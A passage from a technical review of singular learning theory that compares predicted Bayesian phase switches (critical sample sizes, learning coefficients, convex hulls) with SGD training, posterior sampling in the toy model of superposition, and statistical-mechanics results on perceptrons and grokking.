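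Chen and colleagues' prior terms happen to have the opposite effect, because they penalize the 6-gon most. Including them moves the five switches to n = 75, 121, 236, 375 and 539 and increases the 5-gon's margin to about 2 nats. But at these sample sizes the log odds between the 5-gon and the 6-gon vary by more than 3 nats from one data set to another, so in some data sets the 5-gon may never dominate.

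With four inputs, the order depends entirely on the constants. If we take the smallest λ that Chen and colleagues list for each solution, each represented input lowers the loss by 1/12 and adds 1 to λ. The five solutions, with zero to four inputs represented, then lie on a straight line when loss is plotted against λ, and their phases tie at n = 46. The prior terms add half a nat per represented input, in proportion to λ, so they only delay the tie to n = 54. Whether the posterior passes through any intermediate solution then depends on the curvature, the number of equivalent copies and the sample.

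### The learning curve with many switches

While phase k dominates, the generalization error is about L_k + λ_k/n. The learning curve therefore slopes gently downwards between switches and drops at each switch by the amount we calculated for two phases.

The steps are visible only if the gaps between switches are larger than the widths of their transition windows. This is not the case in the toy model, where the five switches in the table are about 50 to 115 data points apart and their windows are about 50 to 260 data points wide. At n = 350, the 5-gon has the largest share of the posterior mass, but that share is only 37%, and most of the rest is divided among the 6-gon, the 4-gon and two variants of the 4-gon. The predicted curve therefore changes gradually rather than in clear steps. Clear steps require either larger jumps in λ, which make the windows narrower, or critical sample sizes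 that differ by large factors.

With many small switches, we can replace the corners of the hull with a smooth curve. Suppose the loss along the hull approaches its minimum as a power of complexity:

L − L_min = A·λ^(−γ).

The dominant phase at sample size n minimizes n·A·λ^(−γ) + λ·log n. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives

λ = (γ·A·n / log n)^(1/(γ+1)).

The complexity of the dominant phase therefore grows as a power of n/log n. Substituting this λ into the generalization error gives an excess over L_min of

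A·λ^(−γ)·(1 + γ/log n), which is proportional to (log n / n)^(γ/(γ+1)) for large n.

The term γ/log n is the contribution of λ/n and shrinks relative to the rest as n grows, so most of the excess comes from the posterior still being in a phase that is too simple. A forecaster who always used the phase that currently predicted best would have an excess proportional to n^(−γ/(γ+1)), without the logarithm. The factor of (log n)^(γ/(γ+1)) is the accumulated effect of switching late many times. In the histogram example, the loss falls with the square of the number of bins, so γ = 2 and the factor is the (log n)^(2/3) mentioned there.

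The logarithm also affects measured exponents. With γ = 1 the limiting exponent is 0.5, but a straight line fitted on logarithmic axes near n = 1,000,000 would have a slope of about −0.47. If the loss falls exponentially with λ rather than as a power, the excess error is at most of order (log n)²/n, and a direct calculation gives order log n/n. All these cases require the constants to stay small compared with λ·log n along the whole hull, which is harder to ensure when λ keeps growing.

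A curve can also be smooth because the phases are not separate. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) derives the Bayesian posterior for a single attention head, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence. With the usual softmax weighting, the head learns to copy abruptly at a particular amount of training data, which is a first-order transition. With linear weighting, the transition is continuous and is followed by a gradual crossover. The hull describes first-order transitions, in which separate solutions compete for posterior mass.

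### What the order says about gradient training

Chen and colleagues propose that every jump in SGD training has a matching Bayesian switch. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds and the constants are negligible, each jump that lowers the loss must also raise λ. If the jumps also come in the same order as the Bayesian switches, the decrease in loss per unit increase in λ must get smaller from one jump to the next.

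The SGD runs by Chen and colleagues agree with both predictions. On the longest route, training went from a variant of the 4-gon with three represented inputs to the 4⁺-gon, then to the 5-gon and finally to the 5⁺-gon. Over these three transitions, the drop in loss per unit of estimated λ shrinks from 0.029 to 0.018 and then to 0.003. (With the exact λ for the 5-gon, the first two values are almost equal.) For two other jumps, the matching Bayesian switches would come at such small sample sizes that the researchers could not tell whether these switches exist.

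But SGD did not follow the sequence that the hull predicts. It visited the 4⁺-gon and the 5⁺-gon, which never dominate the posterior. At the runs' sample size of 1,000, the formula gives the 6-gon about 99.9% of the posterior mass, but SGD never reached it from the 5-gon. When SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, it entered a phase with about one thirtieth of the 5-gon's posterior mass. This move is consistent with the hypothesis, because the 5⁺-gon does overtake the 5-gon at a larger sample size. The hypothesis therefore constrains training much less than the hull constrains the posterior.

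Free energies also don't reliably predict how long a jump takes. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the change in free energy, by analogy with chemical reaction rates. Of 500 small networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked. Their waiting times followed the predicted trend, but the fit was weak. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, the direction of the trend depended on how the author detected the jumps.

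### Opposing staircases

The two kinds of learning are easiest to compare in a linear network, because we can solve its training exactly. The target map's singular values are the strengths of its independent components. If training starts from small weights aligned with these components, the learned strength a of a component with singular value s grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). The learned strength stays near zero and then rises quickly to s, with larger components rising first. The training loss therefore falls in steps, with plateaus near saddle points, where the loss still decreases in some directions.

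Levine lists the comparison as an open problem called "Opposing staircases", asking whether a suitable measure of complexity increases at each step as the loss decreases. Part of the problem is to define the measure. The learning coefficient describes how the volume of parameters with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε goes to zero. Near a saddle point, however, some parameters have lower loss than the saddle, so the volume of parameters with loss at most ε above the saddle's does not shrink to zero. Levine suggests counting only parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent that describes how their volume shrinks with ε.

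We can avoid this difficulty by treating linear networks of different widths as the phases. Levine's illustration of the training staircase uses singular values of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85. We combine these with four uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, four outputs and a noise variance of 100. The formula ½r(2d − r) gives λ = 0, 3.5, 6, 7.5 and 8 for widths 0 to 4. The first component adds 3.5 to λ and the last adds only 0.5, although they reduce the loss by similar amounts. On a plot of λ against loss, the three intermediate widths therefore lie above the line joining widths 0 and 4. The posterior goes straight from width 0 to width 4 at about n = 3,850, whereas gradient training learns the four components one at a time.

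In this example, complexity rises as the training loss falls, and each pair of neighbouring widths has its own critical sample size. But those sample sizes are in the opposite order to the training steps, falling from about 6,100 for the first component to about 950 for the last. Every training step can therefore have a Bayesian switch even when the order of the switches doesn't predict the order of the steps. The two orders agree if the singular values fall quickly enough, as they do for 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

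The noise in SGD does not seem to remove the difference. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that the noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned that component, but does not fundamentally change the movement from saddle to saddle.

### Two stages in transformers

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the loss-complexity tradeoff in a larger network. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of 16 noisy input-output pairs. Each sequence came from one linear rule in a fixed set of M. A network can solve this task by ridge regression, a standard method that works for any linear rule, or it can memorize the M rules and work out which one applies. Memorizing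 gives a lower loss on the training distribution.

When M was at most 128, the trained networks behaved as if they had memorized the rules, though for M from 16 to 128 they first approached ridge regression. When M was 362 or more, they used ridge regression. Comparing λ and L for the two solutions would predict this pattern. For small M, memorizing has both lower loss and lower λ than ridge regression, so no stage comes before it. As M increases, memorizing becomes more complex and its advantage in loss shrinks. Carroll and colleagues' estimates of λ for the memorizing networks rose with M at first, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the M where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorizing.

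Two results fit less well. The estimated λ stopped rising once M exceeded 32, perhaps because the networks only partly implemented the memorizing solution. For large M, training never left ridge regression, even though the posterior must eventually switch for any finite M. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between SGD and Bayesian learning. Their test is qualitative because they did not calculate when the change should occur.

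Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, did predict the timing, with a different formula. They also compared a memorizing and a generalizing solution, in three kinds of task, and modelled the log odds of memorizing after N training steps as

a·N^p·ΔL − ΔC.

Here ΔC is the difference in complexity between the two solutions, based on how far standard compression programs can shrink the code and data for each. Three constants (a, p and an exponent inside ΔC) were fitted to the transformers' predictions. The predicted share of memorizing then correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the transformers' measured position between the two solutions. The formula also predicted that the time until memorizing takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which matched most of the measured times.

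These results support a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but not specifically the λ·log n penalty. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, the penalty stays fixed during training and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of steps. The convex hull construction would still apply because it needs only a weight on the loss that increases over time. C would replace λ, and a·N^p would replace n/log n. Two solutions are too few to test the construction, but Wurgaft and colleagues propose extending their work to mixtures of Markov chains, where earlier experiments identified four. The hull would predict which of those four solutions training should skip.

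## Checking predicted critical sample sizes against posterior samples

To test a predicted critical sample size, we need to sample from the posterior at many values of n and count how many samples fall in each phase. SGD runs can't replace these samples, because n stays fixed during training. Chen and colleagues ran this test on the toy model of superposition.

### How the test worked

The toy network stores each input as a vector in the plane. If input j is active with strength x, output i is x times the dot product of vectors i and j, plus the bias of output i, or zero if that sum is negative. Inputs whose vectors are at right angles do not activate each other's outputs, so four inputs fit perfectly at the corners of a square, the 4-gon. With five or six inputs, neighbouring vectors are less than a right angle apart, and each input also activates its neighbours' outputs. Negative biases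 suppress this interference, but they also suppress weak inputs. The 5-gon has biases of −0.28 and outputs zero for any input weaker than 0.21. The 6-gon needs biases of −0.62, which raises that threshold to 0.35.

For each sample size, Chen and colleagues generated ten data sets and sampled the posterior for each, using a standard normal prior on every weight and bias. They used the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which builds a chain of parameter settings by following the gradient of the log posterior with some randomness. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior mass. They ran six chains from random starting points, discarded the first 500 steps of each and kept every tenth of the next 5,000, which gave 3,000 samples per data set.

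They then assigned each sample to a phase by how many corners and positive biases it had. This rule is fairly strict for the 5-gon and the 6-gon, which must have no positive biases. With six inputs, only one in 64 random draws from the prior meets that condition.

A sample can satisfy the rule without being close to the polygon. To check for this, the researchers used t-SNE, a method that draws many-dimensional points in a plane so that similar points form clusters. Their distance measure ignored rotations and the order of the inputs. They looked at samples from each cluster at several sample sizes, including 500, 700 and 1,000, and confirmed that the large clusters were the expected polygons. They also checked that each chain visited every phase the other chains found.

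### What the samples showed

| Inputs | Prediction | Posterior samples |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4-gon at every n | 4-gon at every n |
| 5 | 4-gon, then 5-gon; never the 4⁺-gon | the same order |
| 6 | 5-gon to 6-gon at n = 601 | 5-gon to 6-gon between 600 and 700 |

The result for four inputs is weak evidence because the 4-gon has zero loss in that case, so almost any theory would predict that it dominates. The classification was also looser. The 4-gon's biases are exactly zero, and a tiny disturbance makes some of them positive, so Chen and colleagues counted only corners. Four vectors drawn at random from the prior form a four-cornered outline 65% of the time. The visual check of the clusters supports the result better than the counts do.

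The five-input result is a better test of the order of phases. The 4⁺-gon has a lower loss than the 4-gon, so a theory based only on loss would predict the posterior to favor it at some sample size. The free energy formula correctly predicts that the posterior skips it. The formula's prediction of when the switch occurs is much less precise, ranging from 186 to 383 data points depending on the 4-gon's learning coefficient. Chen and colleagues report the observed switch only as a plotted curve.

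So only the six-input model really tests a predicted critical sample size. Near the switch, the averaged share of the 6-gon rises by about 16 percentage points per 100 data points, and its standard error is about 13 percentage points, so the ten data sets at any one sample size locate the switch only to within about 80 data points. We therefore can't distinguish 601 from 539, the value we get from estimated learning coefficients. The prediction of 445, which leaves out the constants, is harder to reconcile with the samples.

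### Which likelihood the sampler used

The prediction of 601 applies only if the sampler used the whole squared error as its loss. The likelihood stated in the paper multiplies the squared error by ½, which would put n_cr at about 1,317 with the same constants. Chen and colleagues say in their appendix that they used this likelihood for sampling.

At n = 1,000, the 6-gon should hold 99.9% of the posterior in an average sample if the likelihood uses the whole squared error, but only 6% if it includes the ½. The 6-gon dominated the posterior samples at this size. So either the sampler used the whole squared error and the prediction succeeded, or it used the stated likelihood, with the ½, and the predicted critical sample size was too high by a factor of about two.

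The published text doesn't show which of these happened. In the run at n = 1,000 that Chen and colleagues plot, every chain also visited phases other than the 6-gon, which slightly favours the ½. With the whole squared error, the formula predicts that only about two of the 3,000 samples would be in the 5-gon for an average data set, too few for all six chains to have visited it. But the log odds vary by about 5 nats between data sets of that size, and the 5-gon would hold more than 1% of the posterior in roughly 30% of them, so a single run can't settle the question.

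The code would show whether the sampler used the whole squared error or half of it, and the losses of the samples might too. Within a phase, posterior samples have an average loss of about λ/n nats above the phase's best point. At n = 1,000, samples near the 6-gon should therefore have an average squared error of about 0.057 (varying by 0.003 between samples) if the sampler used the whole squared error, and about 0.065 (varying by 0.006) if it used half. A few hundred samples would be enough to distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues plotted the loss of every sample in several runs to check their chains, so the data exist.

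### The constants they left out

The good agreement isn't enough to infer that the sampler used the whole squared error. That inference requires the formula's constants to be right, and Chen and colleagues included only the prior density at the best points.

We can estimate the rest from the closed-form loss, using the Gaussian approximation for the constrained directions. With the whole squared error, the contributions to Δc are:

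| Contribution | Nats |
|---|---|
| Prior density at the best points | +2.75 |
| Factors of 2π | −2.76 |
| Curvature | −3.2 |
| Rotations and number of copies | about 0 |
| Free directions of the 5-gon | about 0 |

The curvature term is half the difference between the log determinants of the two Hessians. The log determinants are −22.8 over the 17 constrained directions of the 6-gon and −16.4 over the 14 of the 5-gon. The last row requires a numerical integral, because at a few hundred data points the ignored vector can move well outside the region where the loss is exactly constant. The total is about −3.3 nats instead of +2.75.

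This moves the predicted switch in an average sample from 601 to about 240 with the whole squared error, and from 1,317 to about 480 with the ½. We then have to allow for the tie between the six versions of the 5-gon, which delays the predicted switch to about 440 and 690, respectively.

On these estimates, the likelihood that Chen and colleagues state in the paper gives a switch close to the one they observed (690), and the whole squared error gives one that is too early (440). Their prediction of 601 would then be accurate because the missing ½, which makes it too low, nearly cancels the missing constants, which make it too high. But the Gaussian approximation is rough at these sample sizes. An error of one nat would move the estimate of 440 by about 85 data points and the estimate of 690 by about 165. With an error of two nats, the whole squared error would fit the observed switch well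 enough.

The samples show that this network's posterior switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at several hundred data points, as a comparison of loss and complexity predicts. They are not enough to establish whether the formula can locate such a switch to within a few percent.

### Too few data points

The comparison between formula and samples also has limits at both ends of the range. Chen and colleagues found that the classification became unreliable in the six-input model below about n = 400, for two reasons. Higher-loss variants of the 4-gon, and perhaps solutions nobody has catalogued, began to hold noticeable posterior mass. The posterior also spread out, so many samples lay near the boundary between regions or did not resemble any known polygon.

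The learning coefficient λ shows why this happens. At n = 200, samples from the 5-gon phase should have an average loss about 7/200 = 0.035 above the 5-gon's loss, even when the loss is the whole squared error. This excess is larger than the difference in loss between the 5-gon and the 6-gon. The samples are then so far from the best points that a phase's mass is no longer determined by the local shape of the loss, which is all that λ describes.

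A plot of phase shares can hide this problem, because the rule labels every sample that has the right number of corners and positive biases. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues put samples that fit none of the known phases into a category called "other". If that category is large, or if samples within one phase do not form a compact cluster, we can learn little about the free energy formula from the shares. Chen and colleagues also advise against reading much into any agreement between their curves for n between 100 and 400. The whole predicted range for the five-input switch lies below 400, which is another reason to treat it as a test of order only.

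### Too many data points

The formula should become more accurate as n grows, but sampling becomes harder. A chain moving between phases has to cross parameters with higher loss, where the posterior density falls exponentially with n. If at n = 1,000 the density at the crossing is a hundredth of the density inside the phase, at n = 4,000 it is about a hundred-millionth.

Chen and colleagues show a failed run at n = 4,000. Most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it. Only one of them reached the 6-gon phase, and most of the 6-gon samples came from another chain that had started in that phase. The measured share of samples in each phase therefore reflected where the chains began. According to the formula, the 5⁺-gon should hold less than one part in ten billion of the posterior at that sample size, whichever likelihood the sampler used.

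Running several chains from different starting points reveals this failure if we compare the chains before combining them. A single chain that stayed in one phase would look stable. If the chains stay in different phases, the combined share of samples in each phase is meaningless.

The usual remedy is tempering, which moves from the prior to the posterior by gradually raising the inverse temperature β from 0 to 1. The barriers between phases are lower when β is small. Reducing β has nearly the same effect on the average free energies as reducing n, because the posterior depends mainly on the product βn. If the toy model switches from the 5-gon to the 6-gon near n = 600 in ordinary sampling, it should switch near β = 0.15 when tempered at n = 4,000. The chains moved freely between the phases at n = 600, so tempering should work here.

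Tempering can fail when the barrier between phases is high at the switch. The population of samples then has to move from one phase to the other between two neighbouring temperatures, and may have no members in the new phase to start from. *Quenched Ensemble Sampling* (Yallup, 2026) addresses this case with a method based on nested sampling, which lowers a ceiling on the total loss instead of the temperature. The population therefore passes through every intermediate level of loss, including levels that hardly any tempered sample would occupy.

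In ordinary nested sampling, the ceiling on the total loss is a hard limit, and a sampler that follows gradients cannot detect it before reaching it. Yallup weights each parameter setting below the ceiling by (E − U)², where E is the ceiling and U is the setting's total loss. This weight falls smoothly to zero at the ceiling, so its gradient steers the sampler away. The prior volume that remains under each successive ceiling gives the marginal likelihood.

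In synthetic models with a first-order transition, the method estimated the marginal likelihood and sampled the posterior where tempering failed. Yallup also used it to compare Bayesian neural network architectures. The same calculation, restricted to one region of parameter space at a time, would give the free energies of separate phases within one network. A population can still lose a phase if too few members are in that phase when the ceiling drops, so it would be sensible to repeat the calculation with different population sizes.

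### Fitting a curve with one or two peaks

In an earlier conference paper, *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning* (2015), Tokuda, Nagata and Okada studied how much data is needed to identify the right number of components in a model. They fitted noisy curves with radial basis function networks, in which each unit adds one bell-shaped peak with its own height, width and position. The true curve had two peaks close together. They generated 100 data sets of 101 points each, with a noise variance of one millionth, and fitted networks with one and two units.

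To detect phases, they defined a quantity that they call the Bayesian specific heat. In physics, specific heat measures how much a material's energy changes with temperature, and it changes sharply where ice melts. The Bayesian version is

C = β² × (posterior variance of n·L_n(w)).

Within a single phase, C is close to the learning coefficient λ, so a plateau in C indicates a phase. We can therefore find phases without knowing in advance what they look like.

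As β increased, the network with two units passed through three plateaus. On the first, the data had little influence and the posterior resembled the prior. On the second, the network used both units to fit a single peak. On the third, it fit both peaks. The network with one unit showed only the first of the two transitions. The free energies of the two networks crossed near the second transition, so the two-unit network became the better model at about the point where it began to fit both peaks.

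Tokuda and colleagues report an effective amount of data, nβγ, where γ is one divided by the noise variance. The second transition came at an nβγ of about 10,000. If the noise has standard deviation 0.1, then γ = 100, and the transition would come at about 100 data points when β = 1.

But they varied β and kept n at 101. With the noise level in their data, the threshold would correspond to a hundredth of a data point, so no actual sample at that noise level could show the switch. Converting the threshold to a sample size assumes that changing the temperature is equivalent to changing the number of data points.

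Using inverse temperature β in place of a real sample of βn points gives approximately the right average free energies, but too little variation between data sets. At inverse temperature β, the noise in the log odds between two phases has a standard deviation of βσ√n. A real sample of βn points would have the same average log odds but a noise of σ√(βn), which is larger by a factor of 1/√β. The second transition came at β of about 0.0001, so the noise there was about a hundredth of what a real sample of equivalent size would have. The 100 data sets therefore show little of the spread that real samples of that size would show.

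### Varying the noise instead of the temperature

In *Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference*, the same researchers later studied a more realistic change by asking how noisy a measurement can be before peaks disappear or merge (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020). They calculated free energies for models with zero, one and two peaks at 400 noise levels, using the average loss instead of individual noisy data sets. As the noise decreased, the best model changed from no peaks to one, and then to two.

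In the two-peak model, C was close to 1.5 while one peak was the best description and close to 3 once both peaks could be distinguished. Each peak has three parameters, and counting half a unit per parameter gives these values. C had a maximum between the two plateaus.

The second switch came later when the true peaks were closer together, and it did not occur when they coincided. A single peak can match the height, position and width of a nearly merged pair, so the remaining difference between the curves shrinks as the fourth power of the separation. ΔL scales with the square of this difference, so we estimate that halving a small separation reduces ΔL by a factor of about 256 and raises the critical sample size by at least the same factor.

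Tokuda and colleagues also calculated C for 100 noisy data sets of 101 points each. In some cases the average over data sets agreed with the noise-free curve throughout. In others it departed from the curve once the noise assumed by the model was no larger than the actual noise in the data. An ordinary posterior with the correct noise level is at this boundary, so the noise-free curve is safest as a guide to typical behaviour.

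Tokuda and colleagues contrast C with the learning capacity, which LaMont and Wiggins studied in 2019 and which, unlike C, depends on changes in n. The learning capacity is −n² times the second derivative of the free energy F with respect to the sample size n. Within one phase, F ≈ nL + λ log n, so the learning capacity is again λ. The two quantities agree on average for large samples, but Tokuda and colleagues find the learning capacity less suitable for analysing how results vary between data sets.

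### Specific heat as a check on phase shares

The specific heat C could check the toy model independently, because calculating it does not require assigning samples to polygons. We would calculate C at β = 1 for each n and look for a maximum. When two phases share the posterior, the difference between their average values of n·L_n adds to its variance. For an average sample at n = 601, with the whole squared error and Chen and colleagues' constants, this difference is n·ΔL − Δλ = 10.9 nats. An even split then adds 10.9²/4, or about 29, to a background of about 8. The peak would be far easier to see than the change in the plateau from 7 to 8.5. Detecting it would still require chains that move between the phases, since a chain that stays in one phase gives only that phase's λ.

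Plummer (2025), in *Thermodynamic Characterizations of Singular Bayesian Models*, studies specific heat and related quantities in four kinds of singular model: mixtures with interchangeable components, mixtures with a component of zero weight, matrix factorization, and regression with a ReLU. Plummer found changes resembling phase transitions as the temperature varied. These results are hard to convert into sample sizes because Plummer raises both the prior and the likelihood to the power β. Reducing β therefore weakens the prior too, whereas removing data points does not.

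The proof that connects specific heat to Watanabe's theory also contains a mistake. Plummer replaces the variance of the total log likelihood with the sum of the variances of the individual data points' log likelihoods, which ignores the correlations between those log likelihoods. Suppose we estimate the mean of normal data, assuming a noise variance of 1 when the true variance is 4. The specific heat is 1/2, but Plummer's calculation, half the sum of the individual variances, gives 2. At the toy model's switch, the same replacement would reduce the split's contribution from about 29 to about 2, hiding most of the peak.

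Some singular models allow a test that varies n without sampling from the posterior. *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models* (Rao) uses linear models with normal noise, for which λ and the marginal likelihood have exact formulas. The standard approximation, which assigns a penalty of ½·log n to every parameter, had an error of (d/2 − λ)·log n, as singular learning theory predicts. This confirms the complexity penalty in those models but does not involve a switch between phases. Comparing two such models with different losses would give an exact critical sample size, as it did for the coin. It would also show how much of the error in a prediction comes from the formula and how much from the sampler.

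## Comparing with models whose size grows with the data

Singular learning theory keeps the model fixed while the sample grows. Physicists who study learning usually let both grow at a constant ratio of data points to parameters. Their theory also predicts sudden switches of the posterior, but these result from a different balance.

### Why the threshold becomes a ratio

Consider linear regression with d weights, each with a standard normal prior, and noise of variance s². To keep the output from growing with d, we divide the weighted sum of the inputs by √d. The curvature of the loss in each weight is then 1/(d·s²). Putting this into the Gaussian formula for the constant, we get a complexity penalty λ log n + c of about

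(d/2)·log(n/(d·s²)) + d/2

when n is well above d. For fixed d, this is the usual ½ log n per weight plus a constant. If n and d grow in proportion, the logarithm stops growing, and the penalty becomes d times a function of n/d. The misfit n·L is also proportional to d, so the free energy gap between two phases has the form

F_β − F_α ≈ d·g(n/d).

The posterior switches phase where g is zero, which is at a fixed ratio n/d rather than a fixed sample size. Because the odds between the phases are exponential in d, when d is large a small change in the ratio near this point moves the posterior from one phase to the other. In the limit of infinite d, the switch is discontinuous.

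### The binary perceptron

The standard example is a perceptron with d weights, each either +1 or −1. It takes d numbers as input and outputs the sign of their weighted sum. A teacher perceptron of this kind labels n random inputs without error, and a student perceptron learns from them, starting with a uniform prior over all 2^d weight vectors. The student's posterior is then uniform over the weight vectors that reproduce every label.

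Each weight vector is an isolated point, so λ = 0 everywhere and the free energy has no log n term. The whole complexity penalty is in the constant term. The teacher's weight vector has prior probability 2^(−d) and predicts every label correctly, so its free energy is d·log 2 at every n.

Wrong students have the advantage of numbers. If a student differs from the teacher in a fraction p of its weights, it mislabels a fraction ε = arccos(1 − 2p)/π of new inputs. There are about exp(d·H(p)) such students, where H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). Each of them has a probability of (1−ε)^n of labelling n examples correctly. The expected number of survivors at distance p is therefore about

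exp( d·[H(p) + (n/d)·log(1−ε)] ).

Physicists call H(p) the entropy and the term −(n/d)·log(1−ε) the energy. The students that are hardest to eliminate differ from the teacher in about 15% of their weights and mislabel about 25% of inputs. Their entropy is 0.426 nats per weight, and each example lowers the log of their expected number by 0.294 nats, so their expected number vanishes above n/d = 0.426/0.294 = 1.448. In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues use this count to prove that above 1.448 every student consistent with the data matches the teacher exactly, with probability approaching 1 as d grows. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin show that below this ratio the expected number of wrong students consistent with the data grows exponentially with d.

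The actual switch comes earlier, because a few unusual data sets with very many survivors inflate the expected number. The correct calculation averages the logarithm of the number. Géza Györgyi did this in 1990 with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from the physics of disordered materials. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) proved the resulting formula in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They give the threshold as 1.249, but *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) and most other work give 1.245, as does solving the equations numerically.

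According to the same solution, just below the threshold a student drawn from the posterior mislabels about 26% of new inputs, and a majority vote over the posterior mislabels about 19%. Above the threshold, neither makes any errors. The Bayes generalization error G_n drops from 0.39 nats to zero at the threshold.

The size of this fall also determines the width of the transition window. Near the threshold, each new example raises the log odds of the teacher by 0.39 nats, so for an average sample the window is about 11 examples wide, whatever d is. That is 9/d of the critical sample size, or 0.9% for 1,000 weights. Variation between data sets spreads the switch over at most on the order of √d examples, which is still a fraction of the critical sample size that approaches zero as d grows. For a fixed model, the relative width shrinks only as log n grows.

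Other problems have different natural units for sample size. Haussler and colleagues consider rules that require some subset of N yes-or-no inputs to be "yes". If the true rule accepts everything, the jump comes at about log₂ N examples, far fewer than N. They also describe "shadowing", in which a group of hypotheses never dominates because the data eliminate it before they eliminate a larger, less accurate group. The posterior skips phases above the lower convex hull for the same kind of reason.

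### Metastability

Above n/d = 1.245, the teacher has nearly all the posterior probability, but the equations still have a second solution with poor generalization. This solution is metastable, meaning that small changes don't dislodge it even though a better solution exists, just as supercooled water stays liquid below its freezing point. It improves slowly as data accumulate, until its students mislabel about 15% of inputs, and it disappears at n/d = 1.49. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) gives 1.492, which the numerical solution confirms.

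Barbier and colleagues analysed generalized approximate message passing, an algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. On large problems, it remains at the poor solution until n/d reaches the second threshold, 1.49. They tend to think that no efficient algorithm can do better between the two thresholds, but they leave the question open.

The teacher is hard to find because it has almost no consistent neighbours. We can calculate from the expected number of survivors that, at n/d = 1.245, almost no other consistent student differs from the teacher in fewer than about 4% of its weights. A local search therefore gets little indication that it is approaching the teacher.

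The value of 1.49 is exact for message passing but less certain for other methods. Above 1.245, hardly any wrong student fits every label, so a sampler that stays in the poor region must be visiting students that get a few labels wrong. Describing these students requires a more elaborate version of the replica method. Sporre's *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks* uses one such version and puts the end of metastability at 1.67.

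Similar gaps occur in related models. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) studied training at a high temperature, where errors on the training data carry little weight and the energy-entropy balance becomes exact. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* (Kinzel, 1997) gives the thresholds for the binary perceptron in that limit, and *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) gives them for a committee of two binary perceptrons.

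| Model | Posterior switches at | Poor solution disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| Binary perceptron | 1.245 | 1.49 |
| Binary perceptron, high temperature | 1.69 | 2.08 |
| Committee of two | 1.54 | 1.99 |

The figures are numbers of examples per input, which for a single perceptron is the same as examples per weight. Those in the second row are also divided by the temperature. The committee has two weights per input, so its thresholds are about 0.77 and 1.0 examples per weight.

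When the model grows with the data, the barrier between phases grows with d as well as n, and the time needed to cross it can be exponential in the size of the network. The sampling chains in the toy model of superposition got stuck at the same kind of barrier on a smaller scale.

### Grokking as a switch of the posterior

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023), Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel apply related methods to networks in which both layers learn. They add random noise to gradient descent with weight decay and train until the distribution of the weights stops changing. That distribution is a Bayesian posterior with a normal prior on the weights and an assumed variance σ² for the noise in the data.

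In their first task, the target depends on a single direction in the input space, through a linear term and a small cubic term. Φ is the component of a hidden unit's weight vector along that direction. The negative log posterior density of Φ is d times a curve that does not depend on d, where d is the input dimension. With little data, the curve's lowest point is at Φ = 0, and the hidden units are only weakly related to the target direction. With more data, two other minima near Φ = ±1 become as low as the one at 0, and some of the units move there.

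The units do not all specialize at once. When some units learn the direction, the network's error falls, and there is less advantage in the remaining units learning it too. The minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of sample sizes, and the share of specialized units grows gradually. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to water droplets in vapour. In their theory, all the units specialize once there is enough data.

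The transition depends on the combination

u = n²·σ_a² / (σ⁴·d·N),

where N is the number of hidden units and σ_a² sets the prior variance of the output weights. The predicted critical value is about 30.2. For n = 3,000, d = 150, N = 700 and σ_a² = 8/700, this corresponds to σ² = 0.18. In an ensemble of 200 trained networks, the cubic term began to appear at about that noise level, and the change became sharper as the researchers scaled up the model. They varied the noise rather than the number of examples, but u depends on n/σ², so halving the noise variance should have the same effect as doubling the data. They estimate that an infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel, which can't adapt its hidden units, would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic term.

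The second task is addition modulo a prime. With the prime 401, the calculated mixed phase runs from σ² = 0.227 down to 0.175. The network's error starts to fall at the first threshold and drops by about 30% over that range, without a jump at either end. A first-order transition in the distribution of hidden units can therefore produce a bend in the learning curve instead of a sudden drop.

It is less clear whether this explains grokking, because grokking is a delay in training and the theory describes only the posterior. The theory also replaces sums over training examples with averages over all inputs, which removes the difference between training error and test error. In the modular addition task, the training set contains every possible pair of numbers. Rubin and colleagues do show that the network in the first task groks, and that its hidden units still specialize when there is a gap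 between training and test error. Their results support the idea that the networks before and after grokking correspond to different phases of the posterior, but don't predict how long training takes to move from one phase to the other.

### Specialization in wide networks

Both examples so far are narrow. The perceptron has one layer of binary weights, and the target in Rubin and colleagues' first task depends on one direction. But Schwarze and Hertz had already found a discontinuous drop in error for large committees with continuous weights in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (1993), when the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights.

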